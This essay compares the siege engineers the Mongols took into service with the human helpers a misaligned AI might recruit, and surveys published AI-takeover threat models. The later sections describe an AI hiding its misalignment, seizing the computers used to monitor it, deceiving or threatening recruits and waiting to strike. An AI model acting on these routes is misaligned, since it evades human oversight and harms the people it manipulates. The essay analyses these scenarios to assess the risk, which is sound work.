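# How humans working for a misaligned AI would differ from conquerors' captured siege engineers

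## How conquerors obtained siege engineers, and the comparison with AI

Siege engineers designed, built and aimed the machines that armies used against walled cities before switching to cannon. The Mongols, whose mounted archers conquered much of Asia in the thirteenth century, began with almost no siege engineers and acquired them from the peoples they defeated. An engineer from one conquered country could end up helping the Mongols attack walled cities in the next.

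Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) expect human helpers to play a similar role for a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. They fear a takeover, in which one or more AIs gain control that humans can no longer reverse. Software has no body, so a misaligned AI might need people to build, carry or unlock things for it. The Mongol conquests suggest that a power can get that kind of help from populations it has conquered or intends to conquer. How well the comparison applies to AI depends on how the engineers came to serve and what kept them serving.

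### The siege of Xiangyang

By the late 1260s Kublai Khan, a grandson of Chinggis (Genghis) Khan, ruled northern China and intended to take the south from the Song dynasty. The cities of Xiangyang and Fancheng faced each other across the River Han, where two routes into the southern provinces met. According to the geographer Henry Yule's notes in *The Book of Ser Marco Polo*, his nineteenth-century edition of Polo's travels, Kublai's advisers urged him to capture both cities first. Kublai's army ringed them with forts and put a fleet on the river to stop supplies, but the cities held out for more than four years.

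In the Chinese account that Yule summarises, Alihaiya, a Uighur general at the siege, urged Kublai in 1271 to send to the West for engineers who could build machines that threw stones of 150 pounds. Kublai asked his nephew Abaqa, who ruled Persia, and Abaqa sent Ala al-Din and Ismail. The French sinologist Paul Pelliot translates the passage about them from the *Yuan shi*, the official history of Kublai's dynasty, in *Notes on Marco Polo*. The two engineers travelled to the capital by post-horse with their families, moved into an official residence, and put up a large catapult in front of the city's Five Gates as a trial. They reached the camp at Xiangyang late in 1272. Their shot weighed about 166 English pounds, if Yule has the unit right, and buried itself seven or eight feet deep. The noise alone alarmed the garrison. Kublai's troops stormed Fancheng first, and Xiangyang surrendered some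 weeks later.

The weapon was the counterweight trebuchet, a long wooden arm on a pivot with a heavy weight at its short end and a sling at its long end. When the crew released the arm, the weight dropped and the sling hurled a stone. The older Chinese machine, the traction trebuchet, used a team of men pulling ropes together instead of a weight. According to a short account from the University of Washington, the biggest traction trebuchets took 250 men to throw a 125-pound object 85 yards, while ten men could work a counterweight trebuchet with projectiles of up to 200 pounds. Yule inferred that the counterweight was the new feature because all six or seven of the old Chinese drawings of catapults he had to look at showed men on ropes.

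Writers differ by about a year on the dates of the siege. The University of Washington gives 1267 to 1272. *Sino-Western Contacts* (1966), an article in a Hong Kong journal of Asian studies, gives 1268 to 1273, and Yule agrees, placing the start in the latter part of 1268 and the surrender in March 1273. The later dates are better, because Kublai ordered the campaign in 1267 but his generals closed in on the cities the following year. Pelliot places the first use of the new engines at the end of 1272 or the beginning of 1273 and thinks even November 1272 is too early. On that dating, the siege could not have finished in 1272.

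The identity of the engineers is harder to settle, because the Chinese, Persian and Venetian accounts all name different people. Rashid al-Din, the historian of the Mongol court in Persia, credited a catapult-maker called Talib, from Baalbek and Damascus, who came with his sons Abu Bakr, Ibrahim and Muhammad and built seven great machines. Marco Polo credited his own family. Pelliot brings the first two accounts most of the way together. In the *Yuan shi*, Ismail has two sons named Abu Bakr and Ibrahim, so Talib is probably Ismail under another name. (Pelliot is less sure what to do with Muhammad.)

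Identifying their home towns means deciphering Chinese spellings of foreign names, and scholars have variously proposed Herat, Mosul, Shiraz and Baghdad. Pelliot argues that Ismail came from Aleppo and Ala al-Din from Mayyafariqin, a town in what is now south-eastern Turkey whose people had a reputation as catapult-makers. Aleppo is in the same region as Baalbek and Damascus, the two places Rashid al-Din gave for Talib, which fits the idea that Talib and Ismail were the same man.

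Polo's version fails on chronology. By his own narrative, the family could not have reached Kublai's court before the end of 1274, a year and a half after Xiangyang fell. Yule was reluctant to conclude that Polo had made the story up, and he looked for other explanations. An earlier editor had suggested that Marco's father and uncle gave the advice on a previous visit, but that does not fit Polo's account, which presents the siege as the last act of the war in the south. Yule also found that the Persian historian Wassaf, like Polo, seems to put the city's fall after the rest of the conquest. Yule still preferred the Chinese annals, which are systematic and treat Xiangyang as the key to everything that followed. *Sino-Western Contacts* takes the engineers' plainly Muslim names as disproof of the story, which is a weaker argument, since the Polos could in principle have advised Muslim builders.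 Polo's chapter in *The Book of Ser Marco Polo* and the Chinese account agree that the stones crashed through whatever they hit and dismayed the people inside.

### Where the Mongols got their specialists

According to one manuscript of Polo's book, the Mongols and Chinese had known nothing of catapults until then. Yule easily refuted this in *The Book of Ser Marco Polo*. A Persian history describes Chinggis Khan as having a chief engineer with a corps of ten thousand catapult men. At the siege of Kaifeng in 1232, the Mongol general Subutai used catapults to throw pieces of millstone, which smashed the towers on the ramparts.

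The Mongols quickly learned that cavalry was little use against walls. Timothy May's *Military Integration in Mongol Warfare* describes an early attempt, in 1209 and 1210, to take Zhongxing, the capital of a kingdom in north-western China. The Mongols diverted a river to flood the city and nearly drowned themselves. *Mongol Siege Warfare on the Banks of the Euphrates* (Raphael, 2009) traces how they came to see that they needed a siege train, to which Chinese engineers contributed. *The Circulation of Military Technology in the Mongolian Empire* (Allsen, 2002) describes a general habit of adopting military technology from enemies and subjects. The Mongols left the steppe with much the same weapons nomads had carried for a thousand years, and took over others' technology as they expanded. In Allsen's most striking example, they mobilised Chinese and Korean seamen and shipbuilders fast enough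 to build a fleet that helped defeat the Song, the leading sea power of eastern Asia.

In northern China, which the Jin dynasty then ruled, May finds that the Mongols gained catapult crews by taking prisoners and by active recruitment, and that many men joined because they were disaffected with the Jin or thought Chinggis Khan a better leader. The Mongols kept these men in separate units, fighting in the way they already knew, rather than trying to turn them into horse archers.

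Later rulers conscripted whole households and sent them across the continent. When Kublai's brother Hülegü prepared to march on Persia in 1253, the Great Khan Möngke sent to northern China for catapult men, throwers of burning naphtha and crossbowmen. May counts a thousand artillerists, while Yule counts a thousand families, which would be considerably more people. Their weapons included a giant crossbow built by Chinese craftsmen, the "ox's bow", which Hülegü used against the mountain castles of the Assassins, a Shi'i sect in Iran. A Persian chronicler gave its range as 2,500 units, usually translated as paces, which would be more than a mile. The historian John Masson Smith thinks the unit can only believably be feet, and even 2,500 feet would be nearly twice the range of any other recorded weapon of the type.

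Many of these people never went home. Chen Chunxiao (陈春晓, 2019) studies Chinese migrants in Mongol-ruled Iran in *蒙古西征与伊利汗国的汉人移民* and finds that the migrants included army craftsmen, physicians, painters and cooks. Most worked for the Mongol rulers or at court and lived near them in the north-west. Some made a living among the ordinary population, and others lost their freedom and became servants.

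Conquerors also got siege engineers from subject rulers. May recounts that Muslim princes from across Iran joined the Mongol siege of Baghdad in 1258 and brought their own infantry and artillery, including counterweight trebuchets that threw stones of up to 300 kilograms at the city's gates. The caliph had warned Hülegü before the siege that all Islam would rise in his defence. The Mongol side therefore used counterweight trebuchets in Iraq some fourteen years before they proved decisive at Xiangyang. In 1271 Kublai had no one in China who could build them, and he got builders by writing to a relative.

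Engineers were a favoured minority among the Mongols' subjects. The Mongols valued a conquered carpenter who could build a trebuchet much more than a conquered farmer, and thought him worth moving across Asia. According to Smith, they generally gave non-Mongol soldiers the worst of the siege work, in front of the walls and under fire, and used what he calls "arrow-fodder" to spare better troops.

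"Captured engineer" here means a specialist from a subdued people who built or ran siege weapons for the conqueror, whether the conqueror seized him, conscripted him or received him from a subject ruler. The men who went over to Chinggis because they disliked the Jin were closer to volunteers. Ala al-Din and Ismail also fit the popular picture of the captive craftsman poorly. One Mongol ruler sent them to another; they did not come from the besieged cities. Mongol princes shared out other skilled households in much the same way. Pelliot quotes a Chinese record of more than 7,000 families of hunters and falconers whom Chinggis had gathered in various districts of China and whom the dynasty placed under Hülegü's authority. In 1275 Abaqa, by then ruling in Persia, asked Kublai's court to take them over, and they passed to the Ministry of War. If Pelliot is right about the engineers' home towns,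 both came from the region that Hülegü's armies had overrun around 1260, so conquest may have brought them into Abaqa's service in the first place. The passages he translates don't establish whether it did.

The Mongols got much of their best siege work from people with no stake in the place under attack. A man from Aleppo who knocked down walls on the River Han was not harming his own people, nor was a Chinese crossbowman in the mountains of Iran. An AI that aimed at control over everyone would have no such outsiders, since any human who helped it would be helping it gain control over himself, his family and his neighbours. The nearest Mongol parallel is the Jin subjects who turned on their own dynasty, though they at least had a rival ruler whom they expected to prefer.

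### The comparison as an argument

From here on, "recruit" means anyone who does work that serves a misaligned AI's ends. A witting recruit knows that the work serves a misaligned AI, and an unwitting recruit does not.

The idea that such people could matter has several sources. Holden Karnofsky, an analyst of AI risk, argued in 2022 that AIs bent on defeating humanity could recruit human allies, and the researcher Carl Shulman discussed in 2023 how an AI might use promises and threats on people it had not yet overpowered. The closest historical parallel comes from Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, who pointed out that small Spanish and Portuguese forces brought down much larger powers with the help of local allies. Kokotajlo's essay mentions Genghis Khan once, in a list of successful conquerors, and has nothing about siege engineers. The siege-engineer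 version is a narrower claim, about skilled labour where his is about armies and alliances, and it is easiest to judge when its steps are laid out:

1. A power that sets out to subdue others can lack a skill that it needs to finish the job.
2. Some of the people it has subdued, or is subduing, have that skill.
3. The power can get enough of them to work for it, through force, payment or their dislike of their present rulers.
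4. With their work, it overcomes people who had been able to hold out.
5. A misaligned AI that aimed at takeover would also lack things that people have, such as hands, certain skills, and access to buildings and institutions.
6. So such an AI could get enough people to work for it, and their work could carry it to takeover.

The first four steps describe the Mongols well. The fourth needs some qualification at Xiangyang, because forts and a river fleet had already cut the cities off when the engineers arrived, and nobody knows how much longer the garrison would have lasted without the engineers. But the cities had survived four years of siege and then fell within months of the engineers' arrival, and both Chinese and Persian writers of the time recorded the machines.

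The surviving record probably makes the third step look easier than it was. Pelliot observes that the compilers of the *Yuan shi* drew many of its biographies from funeral inscriptions and private notices, and he suspects that one general's family notice left out his official troubles. Families put up inscriptions for men who had served well, and an engineer who sabotaged his machine or ran away was much less likely to get one. We can therefore tell from the sources that many specialists served the Mongols, but not what share of those approached did so.

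The argument is weakest between the fifth step and the conclusion. Khans could get enough skilled people to work for them, and the conclusion extends this to a very different kind of power. That is justified only to the extent that the circumstances that made it true of khans would also hold for an AI. Differences that weaken a conclusion drawn from one case to another are called disanalogies, but many differences have no such effect. The Mongols rode horses and an AI runs on computer chips, for example, but that alone has no bearing on whether a skilled person would agree to help. Some differences may even favour the AI. Ismail almost certainly knew that he was working for Kublai Khan against the Song, whereas a modern contractor who takes instructions by email might not know who or what wrote them.

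The two historical parallels also differ in how powerful the conqueror was at the start. Kokotajlo chose the conquistadors because they started out weak. Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, which makes him a suitable comparison for an AI in the early stages of a takeover, when it would control very little. Kublai was already one of the most powerful rulers alive when he sent for his engineers. By Smith's figures, he could draw on 80 *tümens* of Chinese troops for the Song war, nominally 800,000 men. It is therefore selective to use the engineers to show how readily people serve a conqueror and the conquistadors to show how little a conqueror needs at the outset. Kokotajlo calls his own version of the argument suggestive and says it doesn't prove anything about AI.

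Four features of the engineers' situation seem most likely to have made the third step true, and each could be present, absent or altered if the master is an AI. The first is what the master needs. Kublai already had the army, the forts and the fleet, and lacked one machine, which a couple of engineers and their assistants could build. A master without an army, forts or a fleet would have to ask far more of people, unless its other abilities let it do without those things.

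Enforcement power is the ability to deliver rewards and punishments whatever the recruit or others do. Kublai had this power over Ala al-Din and Ismail, who had come to his capital on the orders of another Mongol prince and lived there with their families in a house he provided.

What a recruit knows about the master affects both fear and trust. The two engineers had demonstrated their machine to the emperor in person and knew whose war it was. By then, the Mongols had spent half a century showing how they treated cities that resisted and people who were useful to them.

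The recruits would also differ in their alternatives. An engineer in the camp at Xiangyang who wanted to stop could openly refuse his master or try to cross the siege lines to the losing side. Engineers elsewhere may have had more choice, since others wanted their skill. By 1282 the Chams, in what is now Vietnam, were using "Muslim" catapults against Kublai's forces. A person whom a misaligned AI approached today would be living under governments, employers and police that the AI did not control, and could turn the work down or report the offer to any of them.

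## Three views of how far the comparison holds

Writers on AI takeover hold three views of how much it matters that a misaligned AI would lack a khan's power over the people it used. On the protection view, the differences make human helpers much harder for an AI to get than siege engineers were for the Mongols, and much more dangerous to it. On the substitution view, an AI would have other ways of getting what the khans got by conquest. On the bypass view, the differences are real, but an AI could make them hardly matter by waiting for machines that do the work or by using people who don't know whom they are working for.

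Most of these arguments are about human helpers in general or the conquistadors' local allies, not siege engineers. Shulman gave arguments for all three views in a single interview, so the writers don't form three separate camps.

### The protection view

Several arguments for this view come from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the second half of a long interview with Shulman from 2023. Patel was testing Shulman's scenarios rather than defending a position of his own, so his objections are short. Together with points from other writers, some of them much more worried about AI than Patel was, they make up the following argument:

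1. A misaligned AI would start without an army, police or territory, and it would run on computers that people could switch off or destroy.
2. It would therefore have to persuade, pay or frighten people into helping, and it would need a lot of help.
3. Anyone who understood the offer would have little reason to believe the AI's promises, because nobody could hold it to them after a takeover.
4. A takeover would threaten nearly everyone, including the recruits, their families and their governments, so people would share an interest in stopping it.
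5. Each person who knew about the plan could expose it, and one report to the right place could lead to a shutdown.
6. An AI that tried to recruit people would therefore probably fail, or get caught before their work could carry it to takeover.

Shulman agreed that an AI would be most vulnerable at the start. Large server sites are easy to identify, and a very large model might need many chips to run. Patel thought that even a rich AI would run into trouble, because opening a bank account takes a physical person and the financial system is full of delays and regulations. He also asked whether an AI's dependence on global supply chains would make it easy to disrupt. Shulman said this dependence would constrain an AI that revealed its intentions early.

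Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against trusting an AI's promises in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They consider a deal in which humanity lets a young AI grow into a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and in return the AI uses part of its resources to give people a good future. They think the AI would break the deal. Their reasoning applies equally to an AI's promise to reward a single recruit after its victory.

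They think that people often keep promises, even when they would gain by cheating, because evolution gave them a distaste for cheating that helped ancestors who dealt with the same neighbours repeatedly. AI training works differently and is unlikely to produce the same instinct. The AI would also have no practical reason to keep its word after a takeover, since nobody could punish it. In game theory, players who expect to meet again have a reason to cooperate, but that reason disappears in a round they know is the last, as a takeover would be for the AI and its recruits.

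A promise is credible if the recruit has reason to expect the AI to keep it once the work is done. An AI that sincerely intends to pay might still be unable to make its promise credible. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman wants $8,000, so buying makes sense only if the car has more than an 80 per cent chance of working. A buyer who can't tell working cars from broken ones may have to turn down an honest salesman, and a dishonest salesman who notices this will offer a broken car.

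In theory, programs can solve this problem if they can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, studied one such program, FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. The institute proved that two FairBots always cooperate, even if their code differs. But people can't read an AI's mind this way, and a recruit would have to predict how a later and much more intelligent version would decide. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four, and the later version might likewise not feel bound by promises the earlier one made.

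All this shows that people shouldn't trust such an AI, but they might anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares think people are quite easy to fool about what would guarantee an AI's good behaviour. As a historical example of a bad bargain, they cite Mir Jafar, who commanded Bengal's forces. The British East India Company offered to make him ruler of Bengal, and soon afterwards the Company effectively ruled it. They add that many other rulers rewarded foreign supporters generously, so accepting a stranger's promise was sometimes a reasonable gamble. Their argument supports the protection view only if potential recruits would see the problem in time.

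Patel argued mainly from shared interests. He asked whether governments would realise that losing most of their population was better than losing all power to an AI, and wondered what government would be stupid enough to help one build a robot army. He hoped even China and Russia would refuse. Shulman agreed that the major powers have an obvious common interest in preventing AI from overthrowing every government, but he wasn't confident they would act on it. A prince who sent engineers to the Mongols could expect to keep his throne if they won, whereas a government that helped a misaligned AI would risk its own existence.

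A recruit who learned the truth could refuse the work, report the AI to someone able to act, or defect by leaving the AI's service to help its opponents. The protection view depends most on reporting. A refusal deprives the AI of one worker, whom it might replace, but a report could lead to its complete defeat. Other AIs might also be on the human side. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a scenario in which people switch off all the AIs that might have competed with the rogue one, and raises the question of whether good AIs could have beaten it if they had still been running.

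### The substitution view

Karnofsky's post on his blog Cold Takes asks whether AIs could defeat humanity if they tried, and deliberately leaves aside why they would try. Kokotajlo takes his argument from the conquistadors, and Shulman takes his largely from ordinary politics and crime. Their shared case runs roughly as follows:

1. Some conquerors started with very little force and got most of their strength from local allies.
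2. An AI with the abilities of a skilled remote worker could make or steal money, and could run as a very large number of copies.
3. It could use these resources to pay people, deceive them, threaten them, and make them promises, some of them sincere.
4. People are in conflict with each other. Some would accept a dangerous partner rather than lose to a rival, especially if they thought that the rival might accept first.
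5. Each success would bring more allies and resources for the next step, so the AI would never have to be stronger than all its opponents at once.
6. An AI could therefore get the help it needed without a khan's army or territory.

Karnofsky assumes an AI that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. He estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is more than a thousand times the workforce of Google or Intel, and equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and use it to run more copies.

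The AIs would still need somewhere to operate that people would not shut down, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". He suggests that human allies could own or rent the property, and that the AIs could win those allies through manipulation, deception, threats and "genuine promises". The AIs would promise that they will probably end up in charge and will then treat their helpers better. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection applies to this promise, and Karnofsky doesn't explain why anyone should believe the promise. But a frightened or ambitious person might accept it, and the other methods don't depend on the AIs keeping their word.

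Karnofsky also argues that one report might not be enough. Because the headquarters would officially belong to people, the authorities might struggle to detect the danger and respond. Outsiders might see AIs gathering resources and behaving badly there without grasping how serious the threat was. He expects some warning signs, but notes that civil wars and revolutions have them too, and that people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together.

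Karnofsky's argument depends heavily on the assumption that AIs around the world coordinate against humanity, including the AIs that people are relying on for help. If they didn't, his hundreds of millions of workers could be split between the two sides.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from 2020, Kokotajlo offered a theory of how the weak conquer the strong. He described military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. In his account, the conqueror offers a better Schelling point (a choice people settle on because each expects the others to) than rival claimants do, and beats those rivals one at a time. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, and some rivals change sides without fighting. He was arguing against a model he considered simplistic, in which an AI that starts in a laboratory with few resources needs godlike technology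 to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

Unlike Kublai's handful of engineers, Cortés's native allies made up most of his conquering force. In the discussion that followed, Kokotajlo put them at 98 per cent of the army, even while Cortés was still fighting the Aztecs. In his earlier post, he gave figures of about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allies in 1521, or about 99 per cent allies. After the victory, Cortés sent native armies against neighbouring peoples.

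The other comments on the talk help explain why so many joined. One reader doubted that conquests make further conquests easier, because a conqueror has to leave troops behind to hold the ground. Another replied that many of the peoples of Mexico were hostile to each other and were looking for allies against the strongest local power. The Spanish then left much of the existing power structure in place and treated the Tlaxcalans, who had fought on their side, better than others. Kokotajlo added that empires would hardly exist if ruling territory usually cost more than it brought in.

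Both the protection view and the substitution view can use this history. Cortés's allies had a local enemy they wanted to defeat, and they could reasonably hope to be better off afterwards. It is less clear what a person could hope to gain from an AI that meant to control everyone. But a misaligned AI could hide that aim, and people and states today have plenty of enemies. Kokotajlo suggested picturing a war between people and other people who have AI advisers. The side with the advisers wins, but the advisers end up as the real rulers. In that case, the recruits would think they were fighting for their own side.

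Kokotajlo's examples are also mostly successes, so they show that a small force can grow by recruiting allies, but not how often such a force succeeds. When a listener asked about conquistadors who failed, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and he said that Cortés and Pizarro nearly met the same end. Epidemic disease also helped both men, so their victories can't be credited to alliances alone.

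Shulman's list of substitutes starts with money. He told Patel that an AI able to hack could steal it, as North Korea does, and could hire people "under false appearances", including criminals. He admitted that nobody could build a national army by stealing tens of billions of dollars, and presented theft only as a step toward other covert actions. An AI that made its allies much more effective would need fewer of them. He compared this to the American invasions of Iraq, where he recalled casualty ratios of about 100 to 1, which he attributed largely to the accuracy of American weapons.

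Shulman's more ambitious suggestion was that a misaligned AI could make deals with governments. Countries that had fallen behind in AI might badly want the newest technology, and the AI could offer it in return for buildings, workers and computers. When Patel asked what government would be stupid enough to agree, Shulman answered that a country that hesitated would have to worry that another would accept or that its rivals would pull further ahead. All governments may be better off if they all refuse, but each may be tempted to accept if it expects others to accept.

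Shulman conceded that such deals would involve obvious "trust issues". As a partial solution, he suggested that the AI hand over some things whose benefits the other side could check immediately. This would avoid much of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, since a recruit who has already received the money or the technology doesn't need to believe anything about the AI's future conduct. But it doesn't show that the bargain is wise, because the recruit and everyone else would still have to live with whatever the AI did later.

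The other half of his reply was about threats. If an AI could credibly threaten to kill most of a country's people, the country's leaders would have to choose between certain death now and a promise the AI might keep. Patel thought they should resist, but Shulman thought many would hesitate. An AI could also threaten leaders personally. However, an AI might lack the abilities these threats require when it first needs help, and threatening someone who can still call the police risks prompting the report it wants to avoid.

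Patel pointed out that the Taliban and the Vietcong outlasted a much better armed United States. Shulman answered that American forces could destroy any fixed position, but that legal, ethical and reputational limits kept them from doing whatever it took to suppress resistance. An AI without those limits could use cameras and phones to watch everyone. Shulman was describing an AI to which a government had already surrendered, so he addressed how an AI might keep control but not how an AI without any territory would get its first recruits.

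When Patel suggested that a superhuman chatbot could destroy a country's morale with propaganda, Shulman said that none of this was "a magic weapon" and that people resist persuasion a great deal. He saw money, threats, deals and argument as a portfolio in which no single method had to succeed by itself. He put the overall chance of a forcible AI takeover at about one in four or one in five, depending on the day.

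### The bypass view

The protection and substitution views both assume that a misaligned AI would have to win people over. The bypass view questions that assumption, and its parts are scattered through the same sources:

1. Captured engineers were useful to a conqueror but also risky, because they knew whom they served and could sabotage the work or run away.
2. People already have their own reasons to build robots, factories and automated weapons, and to let AI run them.
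3. An AI that had secretly escaped its developers' control could behave well while they built these things, and act when it no longer needed them.
4. If it needed people sooner, it could give them work without telling them what the work was for. People who don't know that they are helping an AI have no reason to demand a credible promise from it, and nothing to report.
5. Refusal, reporting and defection would therefore protect humanity only if the AI had to ask for help openly.

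In the interview with Patel, Shulman treats deals and threats as tools for a fairly early takeover attempt. In his quieter central case, the AIs have already taken over the computers that developers use to train and monitor them, so the developers see only good results. Governments that distrust each other hurry to build automated industries and armies, and eventually a largely automated army disobeys an order. Karnofsky's AIs also spend most of their time behaving well and waiting for a chance to act together, and *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes how even a lone AI could bide its time while turning people against each other or building a secret base.

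The engineers who built the robots in this scenario would still be recruits, but unwitting ones who believed they were working for their own company or country. Ismail had to knock down someone else's walls for Kublai, whereas these engineers would build the conqueror's army in their own factories, at their own government's expense, and would see no reason to refuse.

Waiting is risky for an AI. Shulman mentions that during the delay someone might uncover the plot, a newer generation of AIs might replace the plotters, or AIs with different goals might compete to move first. *Cortes, AI risk, and the dynamics of competing conquerors* describes how each group of AIs grows stronger by waiting but risks losing easily accessible resources to a group that strikes sooner, so it has to keep recalculating when to act. Support from human allies could lead a group to move earlier. The same essay argues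 that terror, which Cortés used to win people over, would matter to AIs mainly where they needed human cooperation, and that an AI that could easily overpower everyone would have no use for it.

The AI would also have to hide its misalignment, and Shulman calls the plotters' position "astonishingly difficult". Developers train AIs to produce whatever human evaluators rate highly, which might include good plans for suppressing an AI rebellion. They can also stage situations that tempt an AI to misbehave, and may learn to detect signs of deception in its internal workings. No human conspiracy has faced such pressure. If the AIs lost control of the servers, or never gained it, waiting would mostly give people more time to catch them.

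An AI that couldn't wait could still hide its identity. Patel doubted that any government would knowingly help an AI, but he suggested that the AI could pretend to be the Yakuza, the Japanese crime organisation, and say that it needed a server farm because no ordinary company would rent it one. The AI doesn't always have to pretend to be human, either. *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, an article in The Decoder, describes a website where AI agents can already hire people for physical errands. An AI could also compartmentalise the work, so that each person sees only a part and not its purpose.

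Keeping recruits ignorant in this way undermines several of the protection view's premises. A contractor who expects a normal payment doesn't ask whether an AI will honour its promises after a takeover. People won't act on a shared interest in stopping the AI if they don't know there is anything to stop. An unwitting recruit might still report something odd, but they would be reporting a suspicious customer or a strange delivery, not a takeover.

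Recruits' ignorance also has disadvantages for the AI. An unwitting recruit has no loyalty to it and will probably not run serious risks for an ordinary fee. Some work also reveals its purpose. Anyone building a trebuchet outside Xiangyang would have guessed what it was for, and someone asked to do something plainly illegal would start to wonder about the client. The longer and more important the job, the more chances an unwitting recruit has to discover whom they are working for.

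### The four questions on which the views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions, one for each of the four features of the Mongol engineers' situation.

| Question | Protection view | Substitution view | Bypass view |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much would a misaligned AI need from people? | A lot, from many people, while it was still easy to shut down. | A fair amount at first, then less as it gained money, equipment and allies. | Little beyond work that people would do anyway. Machines would take over the rest. |
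| Could it reward and punish people without an army or territory? | Not dependably. Witting recruits would distrust its promises, and its threats would risk exposing it. | Yes, well enough, through payment in advance, threats to individuals and deals with rival groups. | It would seldom need to do more than pay for ordinary work. |
| Would recruits know whom they were working for? | Enough of them would find out, because important work is hard to disguise. | Some would know and help anyway, and others would believe a false story. | Most would not know until it no longer mattered. |
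| What would people do once they knew, and would it stop the AI? | Most would refuse or report, and one good report could be enough. | They would split. Fear, greed and rivalry would keep some in its service, and the authorities might hesitate. | They would object too late, or know too little for a report to reveal the plan. |

The answers depend on each other. If an AI needed almost nothing from people, their trust would matter much less. If it needed years of skilled work on something obviously dangerous, it would have difficulty keeping its recruits ignorant, and its promises and threats would matter a great deal. The views may also be right about different periods. The protection view is most plausible for an AI that has to act early, perhaps because it expects a newer system to replace it, while the bypass view is most plausible for one that can wait until robots do most physical work.

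## What a conqueror needed from engineers and what an AI needs from people

Kublai had an army but needed engineers for their skill. A capable misaligned AI might have the skill but need people to act for it. It could design a trebuchet and calculate its range, but it would have no hands to cut the wood, no legal right to rent a workshop and no way to get through a locked door.

In his interview with Patel, Shulman argued that an AI in this position would at first favour methods, such as hacking, that depend on knowledge rather than on a large stock of equipment. These methods would reduce the AI's need for people but not eliminate it. Shulman accepted that its servers would stay vulnerable until it either controlled society or had machines that could carry on without human help.

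### Expertise, physical work, legal standing and inside access

People could supply an AI with expertise, physical work, legal standing or inside access. These differ in how easily the AI could replace the person and in how much the work reveals about its purpose.

Expertise, the knowledge and judgement needed to work out what to do, was the main thing Ismail supplied. He was hard to replace, since Kublai had to send to Persia for him. Experts also tend to understand what they are making. That didn't matter to Kublai, who had no reason to hide what a catapult was for. But an AI that consulted an expert on something dangerous would be showing its plans to one of the people best able to recognise them. If it had the expertise itself, it could avoid consulting that person.

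Physical work includes carrying, assembling, wiring and repairing. For simple jobs, one worker is about as good as another, and a courier can deliver a box without knowing what it is for. Skilled trades have fewer workers, and a technician who installs a whole system sees far more of it than someone who delivers one part. Capable robots could eventually replace both kinds of worker.

Legal standing is the ability to own property, sign contracts and hold licences, which the law gives to people and companies but not to software. Patel's bank account and Karnofsky's human-owned headquarters both require it. Almost any adult can sign a lease, so an AI would have many candidates. Once someone has signed, though, they are hard to replace, because they can end the lease, keep the property or hand the paperwork to the police. They may not learn the AI's purpose from the paperwork, but a client who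 wants someone else's name on everything is a warning sign. Better robots wouldn't help, since a robot can't own a building either. But an AI that had secretly taken over a company's computer systems might not need new accounts or leases, because the company would already have them.

Inside access is what a person's position allows them to do, such as entering a server room, changing a security setting or giving orders to troops. People with inside access are the hardest to replace, because few others hold the same permission and an AI can't teach it to an outsider. They usually know what the permission protects, so an odd request is more likely to make them suspicious. An AI might do without them by hacking, or by using permissions its employer had already given it for ordinary work. Ala al-Din and Ismail didn't need inside access to Xiangyang, because their machine broke the walls.

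An AI that supplied its own expertise could use people who understood much less of what they were doing. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, discusses an extreme version. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, imagined unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI told them what to do. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, thought this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, although he hoped nobody would put up with it. Someone who hears only which cable to connect next knows much less about the work than Ismail, who had to understand the whole trebuchet to build it. But the AI would be replacing a few experts with a larger number of workers, and it would have to keep all of them from working out what was going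 on.

### How much expert work AI does by itself

AI companies' own research gives some of the best measurements of how much expert work AI can do without help. A misaligned AI could also use this kind of expertise to shape its successors.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the work that the company's researchers delegate to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose between March and October, from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79 per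 cent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

The company also asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests these researchers already see agents as a substitute for many colleagues. At Anthropic, another leading developer, the AI model Claude led 26 per cent of research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that it completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised.

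Human supervision still matters in much of this work. Fortune (2026) reported in September that people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. A person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents successfully finished in four to eight hours.

Agents are weakest at judgement. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which it had found to double about every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. One task asked AI models to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training has improved AI fastest in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a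 computer can check the answer. Training a model to choose a new research direction is harder, because it may take a long time to find out whether the choice was good.

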